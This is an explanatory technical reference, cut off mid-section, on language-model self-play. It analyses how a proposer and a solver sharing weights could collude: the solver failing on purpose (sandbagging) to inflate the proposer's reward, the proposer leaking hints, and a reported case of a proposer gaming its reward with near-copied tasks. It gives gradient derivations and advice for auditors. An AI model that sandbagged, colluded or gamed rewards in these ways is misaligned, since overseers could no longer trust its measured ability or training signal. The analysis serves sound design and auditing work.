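# Collusion and deliberate failure when one language model sets and solves its own tasks

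## How one model sets and solves its own tasks

In self-play, a language model trains on tasks that a model wrote. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it, and a program checks the answer. In many systems a single model plays both roles and only the prompt differs; *Search Self-play* (2025), for instance, uses one system prompt for proposing and another for solving. Training on checkable tasks works well, and self-play supplies tasks that people would otherwise have to write. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Absolute Zero* that this human effort may soon become unsustainable. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, starts from one trivial program and writes the rest of its exercises itself.

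The idea of an agent setting its own tasks is older than language models. Zhao and colleagues trace it to work by Schmidhuber in the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer. They also see a relation to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing earlier versions of itself. But task-setting lacks the opposition found in Go, where one side's win is the other's loss. The proposer is rewarded for tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible, as judged by the solver's successes and failures. If the same weights produce both the tasks and the failures, the model can influence the record that determines its reward. It might learn to fail on purpose so that its tasks look worth learning from, or to give itself hints.

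### Learning from checkable answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes using its weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The variant discussed here, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs only a task and a way to check the final answer, not a worked solution.

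The model first samples several attempts at the same task. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training code then works out each attempt's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than the average of its group. In GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, the group is the set of attempts at one task:

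advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then updates the weights with a policy gradient. For each token in an attempt, it moves the weights in the direction that raises the token's log-probability, scaled by the advantage, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Because the reward arrives only at the end, all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, and a correct answer reinforces the unhelpful steps in the attempt along with the useful ones. Absolute Zero also clips the update, which limits how far one step can shift a token's probability.

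Because the advantage is relative, rare successes count for more. One success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each success in a group with seven gets about 0.38 (this reference's own arithmetic). *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) explains that when all attempts in a GRPO group earn the same reward, the variance within the group is zero, so every advantage is zero and the rewards supply no learning signal. A task that the solver always solves is therefore as useless for training as one it never solves, which is the reason to base the proposer's reward on the solver's success rate.

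### One round of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

A round begins with the proposer's prompt, which contains a type of task, six tasks that the model wrote earlier and an instruction to write something different. The model replies with a Python program and an input for it. Python runs the program on that input, and the value it returns becomes the true answer, so the model doesn't have to supply one.

The system discards a proposal if the program crashes, if it uses a module from a forbidden list, or if two runs give different outputs. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) models such a filter as a data gate, a function that assigns each proposed task a 0 or a 1 and lets only the 1s into the training pool. Absolute Zero's gate tests whether a task is well formed and has a stable answer. It doesn't test whether the task is worth doing, so valid proposals enter the store of past tasks, from which later prompts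 draw their examples, even if the proposer received no reward for them.

The solver's prompt shows part of the task and hides the rest. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. In induction, it sees some input-output pairs and a short message from the proposer, and has to write a program that also reproduces the hidden pairs.

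Then come the scores. Let the solver make n attempts at a task, and let s be its solve rate, the fraction that succeed. The two rewards are:

- solver: 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0
- proposer: 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, otherwise 0

Zhao and colleagues call the proposer's score a learnability reward, and they set n to 8. Other systems use other curves.

The implemented rewards are more complicated than these two lines. Absolute Zero adds a format rule under which a wrong but well-formatted response gets −0.5 and a badly formatted one gets −1. *CompassPlay* (2026), which builds on the same coding loop but changes the proposer's reward, describes the original loop as giving a fixed penalty to tasks with a solve rate of 0 or 1, whereas the published formula gives them zero. Reading the reward code is therefore a more reliable way to audit such a system than relying on the equation.

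The eight attempts used to estimate s can be separate from the attempts that train the solver. The Absolute Zero settings list eight samples for estimating a task's accuracy and, separately, one training rollout (an attempt). *Explorer-Zero* (2026), where the proposer and solver start from the same base model and then train in alternating phases, explicitly separates the two. Eight attempts by a frozen solver are used only to estimate the solve rate, and the solver later trains on new ones. In a design like this, failing during the estimate doesn't reduce the solver's own reward.

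Finally, a single update to the shared weights uses the outputs of both roles. Absolute Zero keeps six separate average rewards, one for each pairing of task type and role, whereas GRPO compares attempts within a single task. A proposed deduction task is therefore compared only with other proposed deduction tasks. The paper combines both rewards in a joint objective, which doesn't specify exactly which tokens each reward reinforces.

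Absolute Zero training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average over coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. It is less clear how much of such a gain comes from rewarding the proposer. On a general 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues got an average of 46.8 when they trained both roles and 45.4 when they trained only the solver and just prompted the proposer. In a similar comparison in *CompassPlay*, training the proposer with Absolute Zero's reward added about two points on coding and nothing on mathematics, though the solver-only figure comes from a single run. So the proposer's reward, which creates the incentive for collusion and deliberate failure, seems to account for a modest share of the benefit, at least at this scale.

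### One task worked through

Suppose the proposer writes this deduction task, with the input [3, 4, 7, 10, 5]. The program and the numbers that follow were invented for this report.

```python
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(xs):
        if x % 2:
            total += i * x
        else:
            total -= x
    return total
```

Python runs the program on the list and gets 20. The solver receives the program and the list and makes eight attempts. Two give 20, and the other six contain indexing or sign errors. The solve rate is 2/8 = 0.25, so the proposer's reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The reward would have been 0.875 with one success, 0.125 with seven, and zero with none or eight.

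If these eight attempts also form a GRPO group, their mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update pushes towards careful tracing and away from the slips, as intended. The proposer's reward of 0.75 is compared separately with the rewards for deduction proposals in the batch. If those averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.30, this proposal has an advantage of about +1.2, and programs like it become more likely, which is also intended.

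### Deliberate failure and hint leaks

If the solver could trace this program correctly every time, eight honest attempts would give a solve rate of 1 and a proposer reward of 0. If it deliberately answers six of the eight wrongly, the solve rate drops to 0.25 and the proposer's reward rises to 0.75. Under the fixed-penalty version, the proposer's reward rises by more than 0.75. The solver loses six points of its own reward if those attempts count towards it.

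Deliberate failure, or sandbagging, is performing below one's ability because failing serves some reward or goal. The definition depends on a difference between what a model does and what it can do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) illustrates this difference with an experiment in which a model gave wrong answers under one instruction and readily gave the right ones under control instructions. Jang and colleagues define the difference more exactly for models in training. They require that the model almost never produces the good outputs on some part of the training tasks, even though it has the ability to, which might show in success on a similarly worded prompt or after a small change to the weights.

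The word "deliberate" can mislead here. Jang and colleagues study a strategic act, and the first ingredient they list is a model's awareness that it is in training. A self-play loop could produce the same behaviour without any plan. If the proposer's reward somehow reinforces the tokens of failed attempts, gradient updates will make failure more common whether or not the model represents the reason.

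The second suspected failure is a hint leak, which is information in a task or its surroundings that gives the solver the answer without requiring the skill the task is meant to train. Suppose the solver cannot do a task, so the solve rate and the proposer's reward are both 0. The proposer then adds a comment above the function that narrows down the output, and the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts. The proposer's reward rises to 0.75 and the solver's total reward rises from 0 to 2.

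Zhao and colleagues have already noticed comments that described what a function was doing, and programs with global variables that could leak the correct answer. But induction tasks need some help from the proposer's message, because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. A message such as "remove duplicates, then sort" may be a fair statement of the problem, while a line-by-line paraphrase of the program leaves the solver nothing to work out. The Absolute Zero prompt includes an instruction to keep the code itself out of the message, but the validation step does not restrict what the message contains.

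Collusion means either that one role lowers its own reward while raising the other's, as in deliberate failure, or that both roles raise their rewards together without the model learning the task, as when one gives the other a hint.

Collusion and deliberate failure are both hard to establish because they look the same as innocent cases in the usual log. The table, also constructed for this reference, compares four situations. Here p is the solver's true probability of success when it tries and has no improper help.

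| Situation | p | Observed successes | Proposer's reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inability | 0.25 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | The task is hard and the solver tried |
| Deliberate failure | 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | The solver fell short of its ability |
| Hint leak | 0 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | The task gave part of the answer away |
| Proposer gaming its reward alone | 0.25 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | The task nearly copies an old one |

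Ordinary inability is the first explanation to rule out, because a solver often fails even in a healthy loop. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of an Absolute Zero run and sampled eight answers to each from the trained model and from the model it started as. They found that the proposer's tasks grew harder over time, so a falling solve rate on new tasks is an intended result of the method. The spread of solve rates can also change without deliberate failure. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one choice of training algorithm made the solver nearly deterministic, so repeated attempts kept giving the same result and solve rates bunched at 0 and 1. Chance alone rarely produces a large drop, since a solver with a true success rate of 90% would succeed two or fewer times in eight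 attempts on only about one in 43,000 tasks (own calculation).

A proposer can also game its reward without the solver's help. *CompassPlay* describes a clear case in theorem proving, where separate models proposed and solved the tasks. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and earned more when training on its new conjecture would push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the old proof. Repeating the old theorem was an easy way to earn that reward. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, whereas under a plain difficulty reward the share had dropped below 1% by iteration 40. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they required new programs to build on earlier ones, and the model often wrote a program that simply returned the earlier program's result. The solver did not hold anything back or receive an answer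 it should not have had in either case. Better task checks or a different proposer reward may fix this kind of gaming, but they would not by themselves stop a solver from failing on purpose.

A builder or auditor can first establish which role's tokens each reward reinforces, then how the proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, then what text passes from proposer to solver, and finally whether the two roles share weights. They can test the running system after that, because these answers determine which of the two failures is worth looking for.

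## Which role is credited with which reward

A failed attempt can raise the proposer's reward, but this teaches the solver to fail only if training applies that reward to the solver's tokens. Absolute Zero's written objective, taken literally, would do this, but its training algorithm does not.

The objective, Equation 3 in the paper by Zhao and colleagues, adds the two rewards under one set of weights θ. Without the notation for prompts and the code executor, it is:

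J(θ) = E[ R_prop + λ · R_solve ]

R_prop is the proposer's learnability reward, R_solve is the solver's reward for correct answers, and λ is a non-negative weight on the solver's reward. E is the average over the tasks and attempts the model might sample.

### The gradient in four terms

The derivation that follows is this reference's own. In one round, the model writes a task t and then makes n attempts at it, y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole round is a product:

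π(t) · π(y₁ | t) · … · π(yₙ | t)

Every factor depends on θ, because the same weights produce the task and the attempts. Once the text is fixed, however, both rewards are plain numbers that follow from the count of correct answers. For rewards like these, the gradient of the average reward equals the average of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled text. Taking the log turns the product into a sum:

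∇J = E[ ( ∇log π(t) + Σ ∇log π(yᵢ | t) ) × ( R_prop + λ · R_solve ) ]

Multiplying out the two brackets gives four terms.

| Term | Whose tokens | Whose reward | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Proposer's | Proposer's | Tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't |
| B | Proposer's | Solver's | Tasks that the solver gets right, including easy tasks and tasks with hints |
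| C | Solver's | Proposer's | Attempts that raise the proposer's reward, including failures |
| D | Solver's | Solver's | Correct attempts |

Own-role credit keeps A and D. Pooled credit keeps all four.

Term B removes the proposer's reason to write difficult tasks. If R_solve is the solve rate and λ is 1, a trivial task gives the proposer 0 under A and 1 under B. A task with two successes in eight attempts gives it 0.75 under A and 0.25 under B, for the same total, but a trivial task is easier to write. B also rewards complete hints. If the solver can't do a task and the proposer writes the answer into a comment, all eight attempts succeed. The proposer gets 0 under A because the solve rate is 1, but B raises its reward to 1.

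On average, term C equals the slope of the proposer's expected reward, as a function of the solver's success probability p, times the gradient of p. With eight attempts, Absolute Zero's expected proposer reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. The first part is the average of one minus the solve rate, and the second removes the reward of 1 that this would give when every attempt fails. The slope is negative once p exceeds about 0.26, so C lowers the solver's chance of success on any task above that threshold. D raises that chance with weight λ, so the solve rate that pooled credit would produce depends on λ and on the proposer's reward curve.

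B and C both disappear if the derivation treats one role as fixed while the other learns. *Survive or Collapse* does this by writing the proposer's and solver's weights as separate symbols, though one model plays both roles there too, and by giving each role its own objective. The solver's objective averages over tasks already in the training pool, so its gradient never reaches the tokens that made up those tasks. The proposer's objective depends on the solver's success rate, but its gradient is taken only with respect to the proposer's weights. Each role then improves its own reward and takes the other's behaviour as given, like a player in a game. This differs from maximising J, so training may settle away from J's maximum.

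### What the training algorithms keep

Absolute Zero's reward rule, Equation 6, gives a response either the reward of the role that produced it or a format penalty. Its estimator, TRR++, then normalises that reward using the average and spread for its own task type and role, so the reward for proposing a deduction task is never used to compute the advantage of an attempt to solve one. These are terms A and D. Neither formula contains λ, and the published training settings give no value for it. Separate normalisation replaces λ by putting both roles' advantages on the same scale.

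*Search Self-play* separates the roles more visibly. It updates the same model first for the solver and then for the proposer, and neither update applies one role's reward to the other role's tokens. The solver's update uses GRPO, with an advantage equal to the reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The proposer's update uses REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method that here multiplies the log-probability gradient by the reward itself.

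The paper also contains a version of term B, a cooperative objective that rewards the proposer when the solver, given the proposer's search results, answers correctly. Training on this objective and the competitive one together proved inefficient, so the final method uses the cooperative condition only to filter tasks.

A training loop can add the two roles' losses without pooling their credit. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, train one 3-billion-parameter model as both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which follows them. They compute each role's advantages and loss from that role's own reward, then add the two losses and take one gradient step. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each role is still credited only with its own reward. Credit is pooled only if the rewards themselves are added, before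 the advantages are computed.

Released code for Absolute Zero partly supports the reading that each role has separate examples, which feed one update. A copy of the training script that hjkim00 uploaded to Hugging Face contains the comment "generator one batch, solver one batch". The script sets the number of examples in an update to the batch size times the number of task types, and doubles it if the proposer is training. With the published settings, that makes 64 × 3 × 2 = 384 examples, all for a single trainable model. But a separate trainer class handles the advantages, and the script registers a critic (a model that predicts future reward), which TRR++ doesn't need. An auditor would have to read the trainer class and check which estimator the configuration selects.

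Prose descriptions are even less reliable. In *reproducing absolute zero*, Wingard reports a small replication with a 3-billion-parameter model and a narrow family of number problems. He describes two reward functions, one for each role, and elsewhere a "joint reward" that depends on both solving and proposing. Around step 180, the proposer's reward rose while the solver's accuracy on held-out problems fell, which is what term C would produce. But the proposer's reward rose only from negative values to 0, because the model had learned to format its tasks, and it was not yet earning anything for difficulty. Wingard guesses that learning the proposal format somehow made the model worse at solving or formatting the held-out problems.

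### Why the failure that pays is the failure that training removes

Under own-role credit, the solver's tokens are rewarded only for correctness. In a GRPO group of eight attempts with k successes, the mean reward is k/8 and the standard deviation is √(k(8 − k))/8, so each success has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(8 − k)). The formula for successes also appears in AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning codebase.

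Suppose a simplified solver's behavior on the task depends on one number, the log-odds of success. Raising it slightly increases the log-probability of a success at a rate of 1 − p and reduces that of a failure at a rate of p. Weighting these changes by the advantages and summing over the group gives a gradient on the log-odds of √(k(8 − k)), whatever the value of p. The table compares this with Absolute Zero's proposer reward (own calculation).

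| Successes in 8 | Proposer's reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Push towards success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 0.125 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The proposer earns a reward in exactly the rows where the solver's update pushes towards success. In the earlier example, the solver deliberately fails six of eight attempts at a task it has mastered. The proposer earns 0.75, but the update reinforces the two successes and discourages the six failures. The solver therefore fails less often next time, and the proposer's reward shrinks as the solve rate rises. If the solver fails all eight attempts, the update does not discourage the failures, but the proposer earns nothing.

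This works without detecting that the failures are deliberate, because GRPO gives an honest error and a deliberate one the same advantage. The argument also requires no assumption about the model's knowledge or goals, so it is stronger than one that relies on the model being too simple to scheme.

Absolute Zero itself compares each training attempt with attempts at other tasks of the same type. Suppose 60% of the deduction attempts are correct, earning 1, and the rest are wrong but well formatted, earning −0.5. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.73, so a success has an advantage of about +0.82 and a failure about −1.22 (own calculation). The direction is the same as before, but a wrong answer now gets a negative advantage even on a task the solver never solves, because successes on other tasks raise the average. This helps the solver by making the sampled wrong answer less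 likely, though it doesn't indicate the right one.

### Where the argument weakens

The argument depends on the solver training on the attempts that determine the proposer's reward, but often it doesn't. *Survive or Collapse* draws eight fresh attempts to score a proposed task and trains the solver on separate groups of sixteen. The training tasks come from a pool that favours recent proposals but includes older ones. As in Absolute Zero, a failure during scoring therefore carries no penalty for the solver. But term C doesn't apply to the scoring attempts either, so no update reinforces the failure.

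This matters less if scoring and training attempts look the same to the model. In *Survive or Collapse*, both use the same solver prompt. A model that can't tell them apart will fail at the same rate in both, and training on one set reduces failures in the other. This protection is weaker if the model can recognize scoring attempts, for example by a different system prompt, a shorter token limit or the absence of a tool that is available only in training. It is also weaker for tasks that the system scores but never trains on, because any correction has to carry over from similar tasks. Own-role credit doesn't reward failing only during scoring, so that habit would need another cause. The model might have had a plan to do so before this training began, or the proposer's updates might change the solver indirectly through the shared weights.

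The easiest precaution is to use the same prompt, sampling settings and tools for the scoring attempts and the training attempts. Training on the scoring attempts removes more of the difference between them, but the scoring attempts must then come from the current weights.

The situation is different for a solver that almost never succeeds, with a small chance q of success on each attempt. A fraction of about 8q of its groups contain a success and so produce an update, while the expected proposer reward under Absolute Zero's rule is about 7q. At q = 0.01, about 7.7% of groups produce an update and the average proposer reward is 0.067 (own calculation). Near-total failure, which is the kind that Jang and colleagues defined for models in training, can therefore persist under GRPO because so few updates correct it. But the proposer's reward is also close to zero, so it does little to push the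 system towards such failure.

That reassurance depends on the proposer getting no reward when the solve rate is zero, but several systems do reward it then. *Search Self-play* and *Survive or Collapse* give the proposer a reward of one minus the solve rate, even for tasks that nobody solves. The Challenger in *Language Self-Play* likewise gains most when the Solver's reward is lowest. At q = 0.01, a proposer rewarded with one minus the solve rate receives 0.99 on average, while about 92% of the solver's groups of eight contain no correct answer and so produce no update. GRPO therefore does little to correct the failures that give the proposer its highest rewards.

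Even there, the proposer's reward doesn't teach the solver to fail, because term C is still absent. It does encourage the proposer to write impossible or faulty tasks, which is why these systems rely more heavily on checks that a task has an answer. But if the solver has stopped succeeding for some other reason, neither reward will lead it to succeed again. An auditor who relies on the argument from group advantages should therefore first check what reward the proposer gets when the solver has zero successes.

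### How the dropped terms can return by accident

The most direct way to credit one role with the other's reward is to put both roles in one conversation with one final reward. The task tokens and answer tokens then share one advantage, computed from that reward. If the reward is correctness, the proposer's tokens are also credited with it, which activates term B; if it is learnability, the solver's tokens are also credited with it, which activates term C.

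Suppose eight conversations start from the same prompt. In four, the model writes a trivial task and solves it, and in the other four it writes a hard task and fails. With correctness as the reward, every token in the first four conversations has an advantage of +1 and every token in the others has an advantage of −1. The model becomes more likely to write trivial tasks, though its ability to solve hard ones may not have changed.

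In *CoCoA*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deliberately join roles in this way in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. One role writes down what the model already knows, another summarises the documents and a third reasons to an answer. For training, they concatenate the three outputs into one long response, keep the examples that pass a check against the reference answers, and fine-tune a model on the whole text. The method is supervised fine-tuning, with a variant that uses preferred and rejected responses, so it involves no advantages. As in the single conversation, though, a correct final answer counts in favour of every role's text. This suits roles with a common goal, but it would defeat the purpose of a proposer, which is supposed to make the solver's work harder.

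A faulty token mask has a similar effect. The solver's prompt contains the task, which the proposer wrote. Training normally masks out the prompt and applies the solver's reward only to the response. If the mask fails to exclude the prompt, training also applies the solver's reward to the text of the task. This reintroduces term B, even though the code keeps the two rewards separate.

Reward can also reach earlier tokens through a learned value function. PPO, an older and still common algorithm, trains a separate model to predict future reward and uses it to estimate an advantage for each token. REINFORCE-style methods do without this model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) explains. The usual estimator compares the prediction at each token with the reward received there plus the prediction at the next token. For each token, it then adds up these differences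 from that token onward, giving distant ones less weight. Reward that the trainer enters at one token therefore also affects the advantages of the tokens before it.

The estimator does not account for which role wrote a token. In verl, the library on which both Absolute Zero and *Search Self-play* build, its only inputs are token rewards, predicted values, a mask for the end of the response and two decay factors. If the task and the attempt are in one sequence, the solver's reward is also credited to the proposer's tokens. The proposer can receive credit even before the program checks an answer, because an easy task leads to a high predicted value at the solver's first token, and that value enters the advantage of the proposer's last token.

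Term C depends on where the trainer places the proposer's reward. If it goes at the end of the task text, it can't reach the solver's tokens, which come later. But the trainer can compute that reward only after the attempts are finished, so the natural place for it is the end of the whole sequence, where it is credited to the solver's answer too. Keeping the roles in separate sequences prevents both leaks. If they must share a sequence, the estimator should treat the end of the proposer's turn as the end of an episode, so that neither reward nor prediction crosses it.

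A builder can also add the two rewards before computing advantages. The effect on the solver then depends on the baseline. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each of two tasks and gets all eight right on the first and two right on the second. The proposer earns 0 for the first task and 0.75 for the second. The table, constructed for this reference, shows the solver's advantages if the trainer subtracts the average over all sixteen attempts.

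| Reward on the solver's tokens | Success on the task solved 8 of 8 | Success on the task solved 2 of 8 | Failure on the task solved 2 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Correctness plus proposer's reward | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Correctness plus twice the proposer's reward | −0.375 | +1.125 | +0.125 |

Adding the proposer's reward to the solver's with equal weight shrinks the penalty for failure and leaves perfect performance with no credit. If the proposer's reward is counted twice, training reinforces failures and discourages attempts at the task the solver had mastered. The solver then behaves as if it were failing deliberately, only because the two rewards were wrongly added together.

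GRPO would hide the same mistake on the solver's side. All eight attempts at a task share the same proposer reward, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the ordinary advantages. This protection is accidental, and it disappears if someone later switches from a group average to a batch average, as TRR++ does, without first separating the rewards. The proposer lacks this protection with either average, because the trainer compares its reward across different tasks. If that reward includes the solve rate, term B is active.

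Partial pooling can be deliberate. Kuba and colleagues found that some runs of their competitive game degenerated into nonsense, so they added a quality score from zero to seven to the Solver's reward, and the average of that score to the Challenger's reward. A frozen copy of the original model gives the score, and most of its criteria concern the Solver's response. The Challenger therefore gets some credit for how well the Solver answers, a limited form of term B. This gives the Challenger a reason to write requests that are easy to answer well, which works against its main incentive to write hard ones. The Solver gets no share of the Challenger's reward for difficulty, so term C is absent. Kuba and colleagues report that with the quality score, training could continue effectively indefinitely. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model,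 slightly more than the 40.1% it won without the score.

### Why a shared average is usually harmless

A trainer may subtract one average reward, taken over both roles, from every reward in the batch. This doesn't change the expected update if the average doesn't depend on the attempt being scored, though it can look like pooling in code because the proposer's reward appears in the formula for the solver's advantage. The probabilities of all possible attempts always add up to 1, so no change to the weights can make every attempt more likely. The log-probability gradient therefore averages to zero over attempts, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero.

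In practice the average does depend slightly on the attempt. If the attempt also helped to score the task, the proposer's reward for that task has weight 1/N in an average over N examples, so subtracting the average adds −1/N times term C. This addition is tiny in a batch of 384 examples, and where C would favour failure, it has the opposite effect (own derivation).

Sharing one baseline between proposers and solvers mainly adds noise. If proposers average 0.4 and solvers 0.8, a shared average of 0.6 gives most proposals a negative advantage and most attempts a positive one in every batch. These effects cancel out only over many samples. Zhao and colleagues present their six separate baselines as a way of reducing variance, which is reason enough to use them. The safeguard against collusion comes from a different rule, that each response starts out with only its own role's reward.

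### One reward for both roles

When one role's gain is exactly the other's loss, pooling their rewards with equal weights makes the expected update zero. In *Search Self-play*, the proposer earns one minus the solve rate and the solver earns the solve rate on average, so the two always add up to 1. If a builder pooled these rewards equally, term B would cancel term A, and term C would cancel term D. The bug would be easy to notice, because the total reward would stay flat and the model would learn nothing except by chance. With unequal weights, the reward with the larger weight would set the direction of the update, and if that were the proposer's, the solver would drift towards failure.

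Absolute Zero's proposer reward is one minus the solve rate, except that it is zero when no attempt succeeds. Pooling the two roles' rewards equally would therefore cancel them here too, leaving only an incentive to solve each task at least once. The solver might just stop improving on tasks it can already solve some of the time, so a builder who tests for accidental pooling by looking for a sudden fall in the solve rate could miss it.

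In *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), an Engineer writes a harness, a program that runs around a language model and guides it through a task, for instance by keeping track of completed steps. A Solver then carries out the task under that harness. The system gives both roles the same reward for the Solver's success, and each updates only on its own tokens. The roles are separate models with separate critics, and the system normalises their returns separately because the Engineer writes once while the Solver acts over many turns.

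In the four-term gradient, this arrangement corresponds to terms B and D. The Engineer's tokens are credited with the reward for the Solver's success, and there is no difficulty reward that could reach the Solver and encourage failure. The Engineer gains by making the Solver's work easier, which it can legitimately do by giving hints. It can't gain by choosing an easier task, because the benchmark supplies the tasks.

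Sharing the outcome wasn't enough to make the two roles work well together. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based world, the version with only the shared reward succeeded on 88.5% of tasks, slightly below the 89.5% that Wu and colleagues report for training the Solver without a learned harness. The full system, which still rewards each role for the same outcome, reached 97.0%. It adds more information for the critics, separate scaling of returns, extra updates for the Solver, and a weight on each update that reflects how typical the partner's recorded behaviour still is. That weight stays between 0.5 and 2, so it changes the size of an update but not its direction.

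The shared reward is safe in *JoMoHa* because neither role controls the task. In a proposer–solver system, the proposer would control it, and making the task easier would be the quickest way for both roles to earn more reward.

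## How the proposer's reward decides whether failure pays

If a trainer applies the proposer's reward to the solver's tokens, the solver learns to fail only when failing raises that reward. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. Under other rules, it is highest when the solver succeeds half the time or always fails, and some newer rules depend on more than the solve rate.

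### The reward a proposer can expect

A solve rate from eight attempts is a noisy estimate, so the same task can earn quite different rewards on different occasions. Over many rounds, training responds to the expected reward at the solver's true success probability p. The formula given earlier for Absolute Zero's eight attempts becomes, for n attempts:

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The proposer's expected reward peaks at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)) (own derivation). With eight attempts, the peak is at the 0.26 found earlier, where the expected reward is 0.65. It moves to 0.37 with four attempts, 0.17 with sixteen and 0.06 with sixty-four. More attempts make it easier to tell a rarely solved task from an impossible one, so the proposer can aim for harder tasks without often getting zero reward. A builder who raises n to estimate p more accurately therefore also makes the reward favour harder tasks.

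Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one 32-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs in real software repositories and to repair them. The role that plants the bug is the proposer, and its reward is:

- −1 if the bug fails a set of consistency checks
- −α if the solve rate is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s for any other solve rate

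With α set to 0.8, the reward for a valid bug is always 1.8 times Absolute Zero's, minus 0.8 (own derivation). This holds even at s = 1, where the third line would give −α anyway. The table shows the expected reward under both rules with eight attempts.

| True success probability p | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
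| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.80 |

Stretching or shifting a curve vertically doesn't change where it peaks, so the best p is 0.26 in both systems. Wei and colleagues plot the expected reward and put the optimum at around 0.2. The difference hardly matters, because a proposer at 0.2 still gets 97% of the maximum reward on Absolute Zero's scale.

The rescaling changes how much lower the reward is for an invalid task than for a valid but useless one. In Absolute Zero, a useless task receives 0 and an invalid one −1. In Self-play SWE-RL, the rewards are −0.8 and −1, so the proposer loses only 0.2 more by failing the checks than by writing a valid bug that the solver can't fix.

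### What pooled credit would teach a capable solver

Suppose a solver could solve a certain task every time. Under pooled credit, training moves it towards the success probability that maximises the sum of the two rewards, with weight λ on its own:

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸ + λp

With λ = 0.5, the sum peaks at 0.79 when p = 0.33, compared with 0.50 when the solver always succeeds. A solver able to solve every task would therefore learn to fail two attempts in three. With λ = 1, the two rewards largely cancel, so the solver gains nothing by failing. It also loses almost nothing, since succeeding half the time still gives 0.996 out of a possible 1 (own calculation).

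The threshold of λ = 1 is the same for any number of attempts. When the solver succeeds almost every time, each extra percentage point of failure raises the proposer's expected reward by about 0.01 and lowers the solver's by 0.01.

The scoring details can move this threshold. Zhao and colleagues give a wrong but well-formatted answer −0.5 instead of 0, so the solver earns 1.5 less for such a failure than for a success, which lowers the threshold to λ = 2/3. In Self-play SWE-RL, the solver earns +1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failed one, a difference of 2, while the proposer's reward changes at a rate of only 1.8. Adding the two rewards equally would therefore still favour success, but once p is high, the incentive would be only a tenth as strong as the one from the solver's reward alone.

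A fixed penalty for tasks that the solver always gets right has the opposite effect, and a much larger one. *CompassPlay* attributes this penalty to the original Absolute Zero loop. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 at solve rates of 0 and 1, and λ = 1. The total reward is then 0.50 if the solver always succeeds and 0.99 if it succeeds 54% of the time (own calculation). The first few failures raise the total most, because one failure in eight attempts is enough to avoid the penalty. An auditor who has found pooled credit should therefore look for a jump in the proposer's reward at a solve rate of 1.

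These totals assume that the eight attempts are independent. The solver makes each attempt from the same prompt without seeing the others, so it can control only the probability that each one succeeds. If it could arrange exactly one success in eight, the total at λ = 0.5 would be 0.94 instead of 0.79.

Pooled credit would also be slow to degrade the solver on tasks it has nearly mastered, because at p = 0.99 there are few failures for training to reinforce. With λ = 0.5 and unnormalised rewards, the push on the log-odds of success is about 24 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.6. The solver would lose its half-learned skills first, so a builder who monitors only easy tasks might notice nothing for some time.

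### Rewards with a different peak

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward the proposer most when the solver is as uncertain as possible:

1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|

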